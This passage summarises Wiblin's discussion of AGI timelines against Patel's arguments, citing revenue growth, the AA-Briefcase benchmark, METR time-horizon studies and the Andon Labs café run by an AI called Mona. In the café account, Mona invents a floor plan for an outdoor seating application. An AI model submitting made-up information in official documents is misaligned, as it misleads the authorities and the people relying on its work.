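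Patel also expected to move the goalposts again by naming other missing abilities in 2030. Someone who can always name another missing ability never has to admit that AGI is close. Measuring usefulness by revenue, as Patel did, avoids this problem because revenue figures can show that the person who chose the measure was wrong.

By Patel's own measure, usefulness began to catch up in 2026. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year by May, after growing at an annualised rate of 8,400% for five and a half months. He judged that very useful agents had arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed. The reasoning that had strengthened Patel's argument in 2025 therefore now weakened it.

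Agents remained unreliable at some kinds of work. Wiblin describes how the company Andon Labs put an AI called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also invented a floor plan for an outdoor seating application and ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Most new cafés run by people fail too, so the losses alone are weak evidence that the AI was unreliable. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that simulates a month of work in fields such as product management, the best model fully completed a task only about 3% of the time.

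Wiblin regretted that no test could show whether AI was improving faster at clean tasks or at messy ones. METR's first study of time horizons had found similar rates of improvement on both, but its tasks were far tidier than running a café. A growing gap between performance on clean and messy tasks would be much better evidence for long timelines than anything Patel or Karpathy had in 2025.
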